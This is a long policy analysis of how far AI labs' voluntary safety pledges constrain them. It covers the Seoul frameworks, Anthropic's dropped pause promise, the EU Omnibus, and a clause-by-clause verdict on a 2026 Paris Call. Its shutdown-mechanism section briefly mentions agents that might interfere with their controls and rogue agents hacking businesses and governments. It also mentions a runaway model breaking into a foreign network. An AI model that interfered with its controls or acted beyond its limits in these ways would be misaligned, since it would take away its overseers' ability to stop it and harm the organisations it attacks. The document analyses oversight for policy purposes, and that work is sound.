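The usual defence of low scores, that the science of testing AI is young, is reasonable for risk analysis, where even the best practices among the companies score low. It doesn't explain the low scores on governance. Banks have had internal audits and executives in charge of risk for decades, yet seven of the 12 companies scored zero on internal audit and more than half scored zero on having such an executive.

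The results also suggest that counting 12 companies as compliant is generous. Under the Seoul commitments, it should be "possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached". Every company scored below 25% for defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many thresholds rely on words such as "severe" that nobody can measure. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* notes that the policies contain conditions for halting development. But a lab that sets its own definition of "severe" can usually decide that those conditions don't apply.

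The scores have limits, some of which Stelling and colleagues acknowledge. They graded what companies wrote, so a careful company with a thin document scores lower than a careless one with a good document. They also looked more at whether a commitment was present than at how good it was, and another team might have scored many items differently. The benchmark comes from an earlier proposal that three of the researchers helped write, so a company that manages risk well in some other way may lose points. Anthropic's leading score is for a version of its policy that the company rewrote two months later.

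### The White House commitments

For comparison, seven companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House in July 2023, and nine more had joined by July 2024. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, divided the commitments into 30 indicators, such as whether a company pays outsiders to find faults in its AI systems. They gave each of the 16 companies a 1 on an indicator if they found sufficient evidence for it in what the company itself had published by the end of 2024, and a 0 if they did not.

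The average score was 53%. OpenAI did best with 83%, and Apple, which had joined only five months before the cut-off, did worst with 13%. The companies did worst on their promise to protect model weights from theft, averaging 17%, and 11 of them scored zero. On six of the eight commitments, at least one company scored 100%.

The score is best read as the share of the pledge that an outsider can confirm. A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because the companies had mostly not promised to publish evidence, and it is sensible to keep some security arrangements secret. Wang and colleagues also note that several signatories largely don't develop their own models, so they may have few weights to protect. Security is still the most worrying result, because the public has to take most companies' word that their weights are safe.

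The high scores need similar care because part of the search covered anything companies had done since the beginning of 2023, at least half a year before any of them signed. A company could earn points for work it had finished before making the pledge. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report the changes they made because of a pledge, which distinguish constraint from mere compliance.

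### The New Delhi pledges

At the New Delhi summit in February 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers, including several Indian ones, made two voluntary commitments. The first was to publish anonymous, aggregated data on how people use AI, to help governments understand its effects on jobs and skills. The second was to do more to test how well their models work in different languages and cultures.

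The leading labs were already doing both. Anthropic had published regular reports on the use of its Claude models since February 2025. OpenAI released a large study of ChatGPT conversations that September, and a set of test questions in Indian languages in November. These projects are useful, and the pledge may have encouraged smaller developers to start their own, but neither promise limits what a lab may build or release. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the pledge seems to ratify what they already wanted to do. They could keep both promises by continuing their existing work, and each also gains commercially from knowing how customers use its products and from serving India better.

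### How companies revised their frameworks

The Seoul pledge has lasted long enough to test its durability, meaning how hard it is to weaken or withdraw. A lab can rewrite its own safety framework at any time. The main thing that might stop it is embarrassment, which works only if outsiders notice the change.

Zhu compared 12 pairs of successive framework versions from seven companies, commitment by commitment. A change counted if it affected, for example, what a commitment covers, how strongly the company words it, or what happens when a model crosses a threshold. Of 306 existing commitments that changed, 230 (75%) became weaker, disappeared or moved to another document. Companies also added 173 new commitments, which this figure leaves out. If these count as improvements, the share of changes for the worse falls to 48%.

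The companies were not very open about the loosening. Eight of the pairs came with some explanation from the company, such as a changelog or a blog post. These explanations omitted 30% of the changes and mentioned another 34% only vaguely. Companies failed to clearly identify 70% of weakened commitments, compared with 52% of strengthened ones. That gap nearly disappears if vague mentions count as disclosure, so it is weak evidence that companies hide bad news. xAI published no explanation for any of its revisions.

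Zhu used Anthropic's Claude models to do the first round of coding and to check it, and no other person coded the changes independently. The exact percentages are therefore less reliable than the clauses, which anyone can compare.

| Lab and revision | Earlier version | Later version | The lab's explanation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | "we will pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard" | Will delay as needed if clearly ahead of competitors, or to match rivals that all have strong safety measures | Pausing alone could leave the least careful developers setting the pace |
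| OpenAI, April 2025 | Will "continue to enable external research and government access" | Outside evaluation at OpenAI's discretion | None |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Safeguards did not depend on rivals | May adjust safeguards if a rival releases a similarly dangerous model without comparable ones | Listed in the changelog |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | Threshold for AI progress "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020-2024 rates" | "substantially accelerating from historical rates" | Said it had "sharpened" its thresholds |
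| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | No clause on rivals | May consider how much risk a model adds compared with rivals' models | No clear explanation |

Removing the "2x" makes Google DeepMind's threshold much harder to apply. If AI progress became 1.8 times as fast, an outsider could say that this was just short of the company's old example, but the new wording lets the company argue either that it has reached the threshold or that it hasn't.

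Some revisions went in the other direction. When Google DeepMind updated its framework again in April 2026, it strengthened ten existing commitments and weakened six. Meta's revision was mixed. Meta had promised not to release a model that it rated as high-risk, and in April 2026 it replaced that promise with a rule that allows release if safeguards reduce the risk. But the new rule requires strong evidence that the safeguards can resist attack, and Meta stated the change plainly.

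### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, best shows what happens when a promise becomes hard to keep. In the first version, from September 2023, the company promised to pause training or delay release whenever its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. In October 2024 it added that if it could not put the required safeguards in place at once, it would "act promptly to reduce interim risk to acceptable levels". Zhu treats this as a weakening that Anthropic did not disclose, while Anthropic described the revision in its changelog as "maintaining our commitment not to train or deploy models" without adequate safeguards.

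The policy faced its first real test in May 2025. Anthropic could not rule out that a new model, Claude Opus 4, had reached the policy's threshold for help with weapons of mass destruction, so it applied a stricter set of safeguards called ASL-3, including filters that block dangerous questions and answers. Anthropic (2026) says it developed increasingly accurate filters to comply with the policy, which would mean that the promise changed its conduct. But eight days before the model's release, the company had narrowed the ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by sophisticated insiders. Anthropic reasoned that the few employees capable of such a theft did not much affect the risks in question. That may be right, but the timing is awkward, and Anthropic alone decided whether the change was justified.

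In February 2026 Anthropic replaced the general promise to pause with the conditional ones in the table. It said it did so because its tests could no longer show clearly whether a model had crossed a threshold, governments had acted more slowly than it had hoped, and some of the safeguards it would need for more capable models might be impossible for one company to build. It also said that defining those safeguards loosely enough to meet them easily would have undermined the spirit of the policy. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive as saying that unilateral promises made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead".

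Anthropic therefore withdrew the promise when keeping it looked likely to become a heavy burden, before reaching the levels at which it expected the most trouble. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers consider this a broken commitment, and that some now give no weight to any lab's safety promises. According to Zhang and colleagues, METR's policy director worried about a "frog-boiling effect", in which risk rises gradually because no fixed threshold forces anyone to stop.

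It is less clear that Anthropic broke the Seoul commitments. They include a promise not to develop or deploy a model if safeguards cannot keep its risks below the company's thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) states that the company "cannot commit to following" its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally, which seems hard to reconcile with that promise. But the Seoul text also lets a company change its approach if it publicly explains why, and Anthropic did so at length. Under that clause, a signatory can weaken almost any promise and still claim to comply.

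The new policy is stronger in some ways. Anthropic now has to publish a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and outside experts must review the report in certain circumstances. Since April 2026 the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its board, has been able to demand such a review. Anthropic also sets public goals that it says are not binding. Its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* reports that in October it met one of them almost three months early, by building an automated system to find ways around its filters for biological weapons. The company assessed its own work, but the goal was specific and had a deadline, which made it easier to check than many of the binding promises it replaced.

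Nine months after dropping its promise to pause, Anthropic announced a six-week delay to its next frontier model. It could extend the delay if it hasn't made enough progress on safety and security by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026) reports that the company also stopped the general release of new advanced models. So a company can keep doing what it promised even after it drops the promise. But Anthropic can end this restraint whenever it chooses, so rivals and governments can't plan around it as they could around a durable rule.

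### Promises that depend on rivals

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each tied some of their safeguards to what competitors do. This can be sensible, because a lab that would hold back only if its rivals did can't honestly promise more. OpenAI limited its clause by saying that before lowering its safeguards, it would confirm that the dangers had really changed, announce the adjustment, and remain more protective than the rival.

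Stelling and colleagues warn that several such clauses can weaken one another. Suppose three labs give outside testers 30, 20 and 10 days with a new model, and each reserves the right to match the least careful rival. All three can end up at 10 days without breaking any promise.

Anthropic's version can also require stricter precautions. If the company has strong evidence that every competitor with a highly capable model has contained the risk of catastrophe, it must match or exceed their precautions, and delay its own work until it can. This condition is very hard to meet at present, because one careless competitor is enough to prevent it and labs can't check each other's precautions. A summit agreement that bound all the leading labs and let outsiders verify their conduct could provide the evidence needed. Anthropic's commitment would then take effect, but only for as long as the company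 kept the clause.

### How the EU softened its own law

Legislators can weaken rules too. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Mistral, asked the EU for a two-year pause in the AI Act, including its rules for general-purpose models. The European Commission refused, but in November it proposed delaying part of the law through the Digital Omnibus, which the EU adopted in 2026.

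The Omnibus mainly delays the duties on high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or decides who gets a loan, from August 2026 to December 2027. For AI built into products such as lifts and medical devices, the date moved from August 2027 to August 2028. The Commission's main reason was that the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

The EU did not delay the duties on general-purpose models, and the Commission's power to enforce them began in August 2026 as planned. A lab benefits from the delay only if it also sells a high-risk system. The Omnibus did give existing products a few extra months to comply with a rule on marking AI-generated content, which affects labs directly but has little to do with catastrophic risk.

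This is mixed evidence for the durability of law. The Commission gave way within months on rules that affect thousands of European firms, but the rules for a handful of mostly American labs survived. Changing the rules also took more than half a year and needed the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states, so opponents could see each change and argue against it. Anthropic's board, by contrast, could approve dropping the company's promise to pause without anyone else's agreement.

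California tries to give company frameworks a little of this protection. Under SB 53, a large developer that makes a material change to its framework has to publish its reasons within 30 days. Zhu found no sign so far that this has made revisions more transparent. Companies failed to identify 60% of changes clearly before the law took effect and 67% afterwards, though the comparison rests on only eight revisions. A company can give general reasons for rewriting its framework without listing what it removed. Zhu suggests requiring a list of every material change. This would take little extra work, because Anthropic already publishes marked-up copies of most of its revisions, though not of the one that removed the promise to pause.

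### Responsible Care

The chemical industry has a much longer record with this kind of pledge. In 1984 a leak from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. The industry's American trade association responded a few years later with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes on safety and pollution that every member had to adopt. In its first decade the programme had no outside inspections, and the association expelled nobody for failing to comply.

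Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme's results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000). American law required factories to report their releases of toxic chemicals, so King and Lenox could compare members with other chemical companies from 1987 to 1996, adjusting for each factory's size and type of work. Members already tended to pollute more than comparable firms, and after the programme started they improved more slowly than non-members. Both groups were getting cleaner, so data on members alone could have made the programme look like a success.

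One explanation is that companies that polluted more had more to gain from the programme's reputation and lost nothing by doing little to earn it. Von Stein found the opposite in the IMF's treaty, which deterred insincere governments from signing. The study cannot rule out that members would have done even worse without Responsible Care, but it does not support the hope that peer pressure alone will make companies keep their promises.

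The Seoul pledge has followed this pattern only in part. The labs with the strongest frameworks signed it too, and several others published theirs because of the deadline. But the eight companies that published no proper framework appear on the same list as the twelve that did, and a customer who sees only the list can't tell them apart. The chemical association later required its members to get certification from independent auditors, which the Seoul signatories have never had to do.

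Outsiders also have less data for judging AI labs than King and Lenox had for judging chemical companies. The toxic release figures were compulsory, covered both members and non-members, and went back to before the programme began. Nobody has comparable figures on how labs test, secure or use their models. If signing the Seoul commitments had made labs no safer, or even slower to improve, no data would show it.

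## Combining the tests into one verdict, with the Paris Call as the example

Without comparable figures on what labs do, an assessor has to predict most of an agreement's effect from its wording, its signatories and the means of checking and enforcing it. A simple sum of the agreement's scores on these tests can be high even when the rule changes nothing.

Two invented rules on outside testing show how adding up scores can mislead. Three labs write the first, which requires them to give testers 10 days with a new model, as they already do. Inspectors check the logs, a regulator can fine a lab a tenth of its turnover, and only a new statute can repeal the rule. Independent experts write the second, which requires 30 days from every lab, but nobody has the right to check compliance and there is no penalty. If obligation, coverage, independence, verification, enforcement and durability are each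 scored out of ten, the first rule might get 50 out of 60 and the second 35. But the first rule adds no testing, however strictly the regulator enforces it, because it only requires what the labs already choose to do. The second probably adds a little, since a few conscientious labs may follow it.

Multiplying gets closer to the truth than adding:

expected change = share of labs covered × (requirement − baseline) × chance that a covered lab complies

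For the first rule, this is 1 × (10 − 10) × 1, or 0 days. For the second, if one lab in ten complies when nobody is checking, it is 1 × (30 − 10) × 0.1, or 2 days. Inspections and fines that raised the chance of compliance to 80% would bring the second rule to 16 days but leave the first at 0.

The formula is crude, since labs sometimes comply only partly and the baseline has to include any stricter law that would have passed without the rule. But it shows why some weaknesses matter more than others. If coverage or the gap between requirement and baseline is zero, the product is zero. Verification and enforcement affect only the chance of compliance, which can be well above zero without them. The Seoul deadline, for example, led several labs to publish safety frameworks although nobody could penalise them for missing it.

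### An order for the tests

It makes sense to leave the effect until last, because the other tests show which of a lab's practices to compare with the baseline:

1. Read the text clause by clause, and set aside every clause that gives nobody a duty.
2. For each remaining clause, check which labs and activities it covers.
3. Find out who wrote it, who pays for its operation and who will judge compliance.
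4. Ask what an outsider would need to see to establish a breach, and whether anyone has the right to see it.
5. Look for someone able and willing to impose a cost for the breach.
6. Check how a lab or government could weaken the clause or leave.
7. Estimate the effect by comparing what the clause requires with the no-agreement baseline.

Judging each clause separately prevents one good promise from raising the grade of nine empty ones. It also saves work, because no one needs to ask who could enforce a clause that contains no duty.

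The assessor should still record each lab's practices on the day of signing, because anyone who estimates the effect later may find the signatories' accounts of their earlier behavior unreliable.

### Which failures are fatal

A text that gives labs no duty, directly or through a government, can't constrain them and leaves inspectors nothing to check. A duty is just as useless if it only matches existing practice or misses the activities where the danger arises. Any of these failures is fatal unless the text is amended or replaced. The members of the Montreal Protocol strengthened their treaty this way when they moved from a partial cut in CFCs to a full phase-out.

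Other failures leave the text usable. Missing labs or countries can join later if the text stays open to new signatories. A government can give inspectors access to a lab that had promised only to report, or write a voluntary promise into law and attach a fine. It can also replace a judge who depends on the labs. It should do this before raising the penalties, because a larger fine has no effect if the judge never finds a breach.

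Durability is harder to classify. While a promise is easy to keep, a lab may not mind a legislature making it permanent. Once the promise becomes a burden, the lab has a reason to drop it before anyone can stop it, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. So weak durability can be fixed, but perhaps only while the promise is still easy to keep.

### Who signed the Paris Call

French President Emmanuel Macron hosted the meeting that produced the Paris Call on 9 November 2026. About 50 people took part in Paris or by video, including Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, and Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft.

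Official lists of the signatories differ. On 9 November the office of the Prime Minister of Canada named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway) and ten companies, and said the declaration was still open to new endorsements. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), published the next day, adds Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom but omits Sakana AI, a Japanese lab, for a total of nine governments and nine companies. The Dutch list is also later than the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), which went online on the evening of the meeting. The safest count is therefore nine governments and nine or ten companies as of 10 November 2026.

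The missing signatories matter more than this discrepancy. The United States did not sign, although Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc reports. China, Google and Meta did not sign either, and xAI is on neither list. None of the nine governments can directly regulate how OpenAI or Anthropic trains a model in the United States. As European Union members, Finland, France and the Netherlands have some influence through the EU's AI Act, but they had that before the meeting.

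Some signatories are also not labs in the usual sense. Hugging Face mainly hosts models that others build, and Synthesia makes software for generating video presenters. The main company promises apply to "developers of frontier models", which the declaration does not define. A company could therefore sign and later argue that its models are not advanced enough to count.

### What they promised

The clause-by-clause reading used earlier on the Bletchley Declaration gives very uneven results for the Paris Call. The last column compares each clause with what OpenAI and Anthropic were already doing, since they are the signatories closest to the frontier.

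| Subject | Who promises | Key wording | Grade | What is new for OpenAI and Anthropic |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Disclosure of capabilities, limits and known risks | Developers | "commit to disclose" | Medium: a clear verb, but no date or minimum content | Little |
| Outside evaluation | Developers | "where appropriate", "consistent with existing practices" | Weak | Almost nothing |
| Shutdown mechanisms | Developers | "commit to implement" | Fairly strong, but with no date or test | Perhaps something in training and internal use |
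| Safety standards | All signatories | "strict compliance" | Strong verb, but the content depends on others | Nothing until an authority sets or recognises a new standard |
| Publication of test results | All signatories | "non-sensitive findings", "standardized format" | Medium | A common format |
| Incident alerts | All signatories | "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help" | Very weak | Almost nothing |
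| Whistleblower channels | Governments | "commit to offer" | Medium | No duty on labs |

Developers promise to "support" evaluation by qualified outsiders where this is appropriate and proportionate to the risk. The same sentence contains a second "as appropriate" and a condition that the evaluation should be consistent with "existing practices and arrangements". This comes close to promising only what developers would do without an agreement. OpenAI and Anthropic already let METR and government testers examine some models on terms that the companies accept, so they can comply by continuing to do that.

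Another passage is firmer because it lacks these qualifiers. It commits all signatories to "credible, competent and independent third-party evaluation" as part of complying with safety standards. If a campaigner quoted it against a lab, the lab would quote the weaker passage in reply. The lab probably has the stronger argument, because the weaker passage is specifically about developers, and lawyers usually let a specific provision limit a general one.

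The declaration's most demanding-sounding promise is "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that are "established or recognized by competent national authorities". Labs must already follow standards that are law, and they have nothing to comply with where no standard exists. The promise can therefore add an obligation only where an authority publishes a standard without imposing it. A signatory has arguably promised to treat such a standard as compulsory.

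The clause on recognised standards could matter a great deal later. Suppose Britain recognised a standard requiring 30 days of outside testing but made it voluntary in law. If OpenAI gave testers only 10 days, it could be in plain breach of the Paris Call even without a legal duty to follow the standard. But OpenAI could reply that Britain is not the competent authority for an American company, and the declaration doesn't settle whether a lab must follow the standards of its home country or of every country where it sells. An authority could also recognise standards that the industry wrote, including those of the labs' planned Standards Authority, and the clause would then hold the labs to their own rules.

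The commitment on shutdown mechanisms is the best candidate for a real constraint. Developers commit to "fail-safe mechanisms to shut down model operations within their control". The promise also covers training and a lab's own use of its models, which is unusual and valuable because many rules apply only from release. Altman's account of OpenAI's pause in training last summer suggests that the company could already stop a training run, and Anthropic withdrew two models from all its customers in June. It is less clear whether either company could quickly stop many agents inside its own systems, particularly if some of them had interfered with the controls.

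Scott (2026) reports in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* that rogue agents have tried to hack businesses and governments, sometimes successfully. Scott also describes the companies as committed to shutting down their systems when things go wrong, but they promised only to have a mechanism for doing so. The declaration doesn't specify when they must use it, so a lab could install a working shutdown system, ignore every alarm, and still keep its promise.

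The words "within their control" also exclude models whose weights other people have downloaded. No company can switch off a copy on someone else's computer, so the exclusion is unavoidable, but it means the promise covers less at companies that publish their weights, such as Mistral. Developers only "acknowledge the risk" that people will strip the safeguards out of published models.

**Publication.** Signatories agree to publish test results in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Labs already publish many results in their own formats, so a common one would make it easier to notice what a lab had left out. The commitment covers only "non-sensitive" findings and doesn't name anyone to decide what is sensitive, so each lab will presumably decide for itself, as Anthropic did when it redacted METR's assessment.

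On incident alerts, the declaration's bold heading is stronger than its detailed text. In the heading, the signatories are "committed to information sharing, reporting and early warning systems". In the more detailed paragraph, they recognise the value of strengthening existing arrangements and of exploring whether a new mechanism would help. The declaration doesn't require any company to report a particular kind of incident to a particular office by a particular deadline. It is therefore weaker on this point than California's law, which already requires large developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, to report some incidents within 15 days.

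**Whistleblowers.** Governments promise confidential channels for employees to report systemic risks without retaliation. The EU's AI Office has one, so the promise may require more of Canada or Bahrain than of France. It adds no duty for companies, but it could help reveal breaches that a lab would rather conceal. The developers only "recognize the importance" of internal reporting lines that protect researchers.

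### Authorship, checks and penalties

Because governments and labs signed the same text, it could go no further than OpenAI and Anthropic would accept. The phrase about existing practices is wording a company lawyer would ask for, but a cautious official might also have written it, and the finished declaration doesn't show which happened. According to the Canadian list, four civil society groups also backed the text. One is SaferAI, whose researchers gave the labs' safety frameworks a median score of 18%. Such a severe critic probably wouldn't back a text it thought worthless, though it may value the Call mostly as a start.

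No one has the job of judging whether labs comply with the declaration. Outsiders can see whether a lab has published a list of a model's known risks, but not whether the list is complete. They can't tell whether a shutdown mechanism works unless the lab lets them watch a test, and the declaration doesn't require labs to do that.

The word "verification" appears once in the Dutch text, in a list of areas where the signatories agree that tangible results are urgent. It is also in the French version but not the Canadian one. The difference may be a mistake or left over from an earlier draft. It doesn't change any duties, because the promises that follow don't include the word or specify who would do the verifying.

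The declaration contains no penalty either. In it, governments recognise a need for laws that clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage, partly to give companies "legal certainty". Liability for such damage could be a strong deterrent, but the declaration does not create it. The existing routes to a penalty are indirect. If a lab falsely announced that it had installed a shutdown mechanism, California could perhaps sue it for misleading the public about catastrophic risk. A lab that had not installed one would be less likely to face such a suit if it made no announcement.

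On durability, the declaration has no term, no procedure for leaving and no date for a review. Of the flaws that could be fixed, the missing review date is probably the most damaging. The companies at Seoul had to publish something by the next summit, and six of them did so in the nine days before it. The signatories in Paris committed to a common evaluation framework, a repository and better incident reporting, but set no deadline for any of the three.

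### The French case and the criticism

Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities* lists what the French president said the participants backed: independent public assessment of advanced models, faster sharing of alerts about serious incidents, and accountability for developers. In the post that Stanciuc reproduces, Macron wrote that the meeting had obtained commitments from everyone on these priorities. That is an overstatement, because Bessent took part but his government signed nothing, and the companies that signed promised independent assessment only "where appropriate".

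The case for the Paris Call is stronger than Macron's summary suggests. Two of the leading American labs signed a promise about shutting down models during training, in a document that governments also signed and that others can still join. Britain, which refused to sign the statement from the 2025 Paris summit, is on the Dutch list this time. A binding treaty could have taken years and would probably have lacked the United States as well. If governments later write the missing standards, they can point out that the labs have already promised to comply.

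Stanciuc reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety organisation, thinks the Paris Call lacks teeth. The group's objection to an earlier law, the AI Act, helps explain what it thinks is missing. CeSIA's *Attachez vos ceintures* points out that nobody may sell a pressure cooker or a bag of cement in Europe without third-party certification, whereas under the AI Act the developers of the most capable models evaluate themselves against thresholds of acceptable risk that they set. The same complaint applies to the Paris Call, which contains no common limit on risk, so even a fully independent evaluator would have to measure a model against the lab's own idea of what is acceptable.

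CeSIA is right about the current text. Its comparison with cement is a little unfair, because engineers know how to test cement, and nobody yet has an equally reliable test for whether a model will escape human control. That is a reason to be careful about what a certificate would prove, but it doesn't justify letting the labs decide when outside evaluation is appropriate.

France's absence from an earlier appeal also weakens the view of the Paris Call as a first step towards law. In September, seven weeks before the Call, more than 20 national leaders called for stronger human supervision of the most advanced AI systems, and France did not sign, according to Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA*. A government can have many reasons not to sign an appeal, but signing would have been an easy way for France to show that it wanted binding rules.

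### A verdict on the Paris Call

Most of the Paris Call ratifies what OpenAI and Anthropic already preferred. The clause on outside evaluation is the clearest example. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) traces the labs' talks on a standards body to the essay that Demis Hassabis published in July. So if outside testing expands in 2027, an assessor can't assume that the Paris Call caused it. Google would be a useful comparison because it took part in those talks but didn't sign the declaration.

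The failure does not undermine every clause. The promise on shutdown mechanisms may require new work, and the promise on standards could become more specific without changes to the text. As of early December 2026, a reasonable verdict is that the declaration has probably changed very little at the two leading signatories but could constrain them later if governments supply standards, a way to check compliance and a deadline.

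Smaller signatories may need to change more. Cohere's safety framework scored lowest of the 12 that Stelling and colleagues graded, so following even ordinary practice at the leading labs could change what the company does. But the public would benefit less than from a similar change at OpenAI or Anthropic, because Cohere's models are less capable.

### Two outcomes from September

The channel for AI incidents that Presidents Trump and Xi agreed on in September 2026 has almost the opposite strengths to the Paris Call. It involves the two governments with the most power over labs, both of which are missing from the Call, but it gives labs no duty and so doesn't constrain them. Its main value would be in a crisis, when it could be more useful than many company pledges. If a runaway model from an American company broke into a Chinese network, for example, the US government could use the channel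 to explain quickly that this was not a deliberate attack.

The channel might still affect the labs indirectly. A government can't warn another about an incident it hasn't heard of, so the US government might require labs to report serious incidents promptly. The labs would then face a new duty, but it would come from the American rule.

The Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, the leaders' appeal that France did not sign, asks for more than the other two, including mandatory testing. It does not bind the leaders who signed it or any lab. The Paris Call cites it among the efforts that "laid the groundwork" for cooperation, but the companies in Paris did not accept its demand.

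| Test | Paris Call | Trump-Xi channel | Call for Control |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Obligation | Several promises by labs, mostly loose | No duty on labs | Asks for mandatory testing but creates no duty |
| Coverage | OpenAI, Anthropic and others, without Google, Meta or xAI | The US and Chinese governments | Leaders of more than 20 countries, without France |
| Independence | Labs signed the text, and there is no judge | An agreement between governments | An appeal by national leaders |
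| Verification | Outsiders see what labs publish | No checks on labs | No conduct to check |
| Enforcement | No penalty in the text | No penalty for labs | No penalty |
| Durability | No term or review date | Depends on relations between the two governments | Lapses in practice unless governments act |
| Likely effect on labs | Very little so far, perhaps some on shutdown mechanisms | None directly | None until a government legislates |

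The strengths of the three texts would help each other only if they were in the same agreement. The Paris Call has the labs, the incident channel has the powerful governments, and the September appeal has the demanding content. But Anthropic's signature in Paris doesn't commit it to the mandatory testing in the appeal, and nothing in the incident channel commits Trump or Xi to impose that testing.

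### Signs to watch for by the end of 2027

Some later events would be good evidence that the Paris Call constrains labs, while others would be likely to happen anyway. Suppose an assessor now puts the chance that it constrains at least one lab at 20%. A common evaluation standard might appear by the end of 2027 with a probability of 70% if the Call is working and 50% if it isn't, because governments and labs have other reasons to write one. Seeing the standard would raise the assessor's estimate only to about 26%. A release delayed by an outside evaluator's finding is much rarer. If its probability is 30% when the Call is working and 5% when it isn't, seeing one would raise the estimate to 60%. Not seeing one would lower it only to about 16%. (All these probabilities are invented.)

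A common standard would still be worth examining closely. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l’IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027, which could give the signatories a deadline, something their own text lacks. If every signatory meets the standard on the first day, it probably just describes what they were already doing, so it should count as a constraint only if at least one leading lab has to test more, test differently or accept a stricter limit to meet it.

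A published incident report would count as evidence that the Paris Call constrains companies if it included information that the company had an interest in hiding and that the law didn't already require it to disclose. OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach without the Paris Call, so another voluntary blog post would be weak evidence. A report sent to other labs and governments in time for them to protect themselves would be much stronger evidence, especially if it followed an agreed classification of incidents.

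For a delayed release, the assessor would need to know the planned date, what the outside evaluator found, and whether the lab waited because of those findings. Anthropic's current delay doesn't qualify, since the company chose it itself and it concerns training. Labs rarely announce release dates far in advance, so a genuine case could easily remain secret. Labs could address this by telling evaluators the intended date when the tests begin and letting them publish it afterwards.

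A penalty would be the clearest sign that AI companies are constrained, but its legal basis determines what deserves the credit. If the European Commission fines OpenAI or Anthropic over the incidents of July 2026, the AI Act will deserve it. The Paris Call would deserve some credit if a government excluded a model from its market or cancelled a contract because the lab had broken a promise made in Paris. Macron's proposal to make market access depend on the Call's principles could lead to such a case, and it would put pressure on Google and Meta to accept the principles too.

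Other events would make the verdict worse. The public repository could still be empty at the end of 2027, or a lab could refuse an evaluator without giving a reason and face no complaint from any government that signed. Lobbying records could also show a signatory citing the Paris Call against a bill that would make outside testing compulsory, as trade groups cited the White House commitments against the Council of Europe's treaty. If the bill failed for that reason, the declaration would have reduced the constraint on labs.
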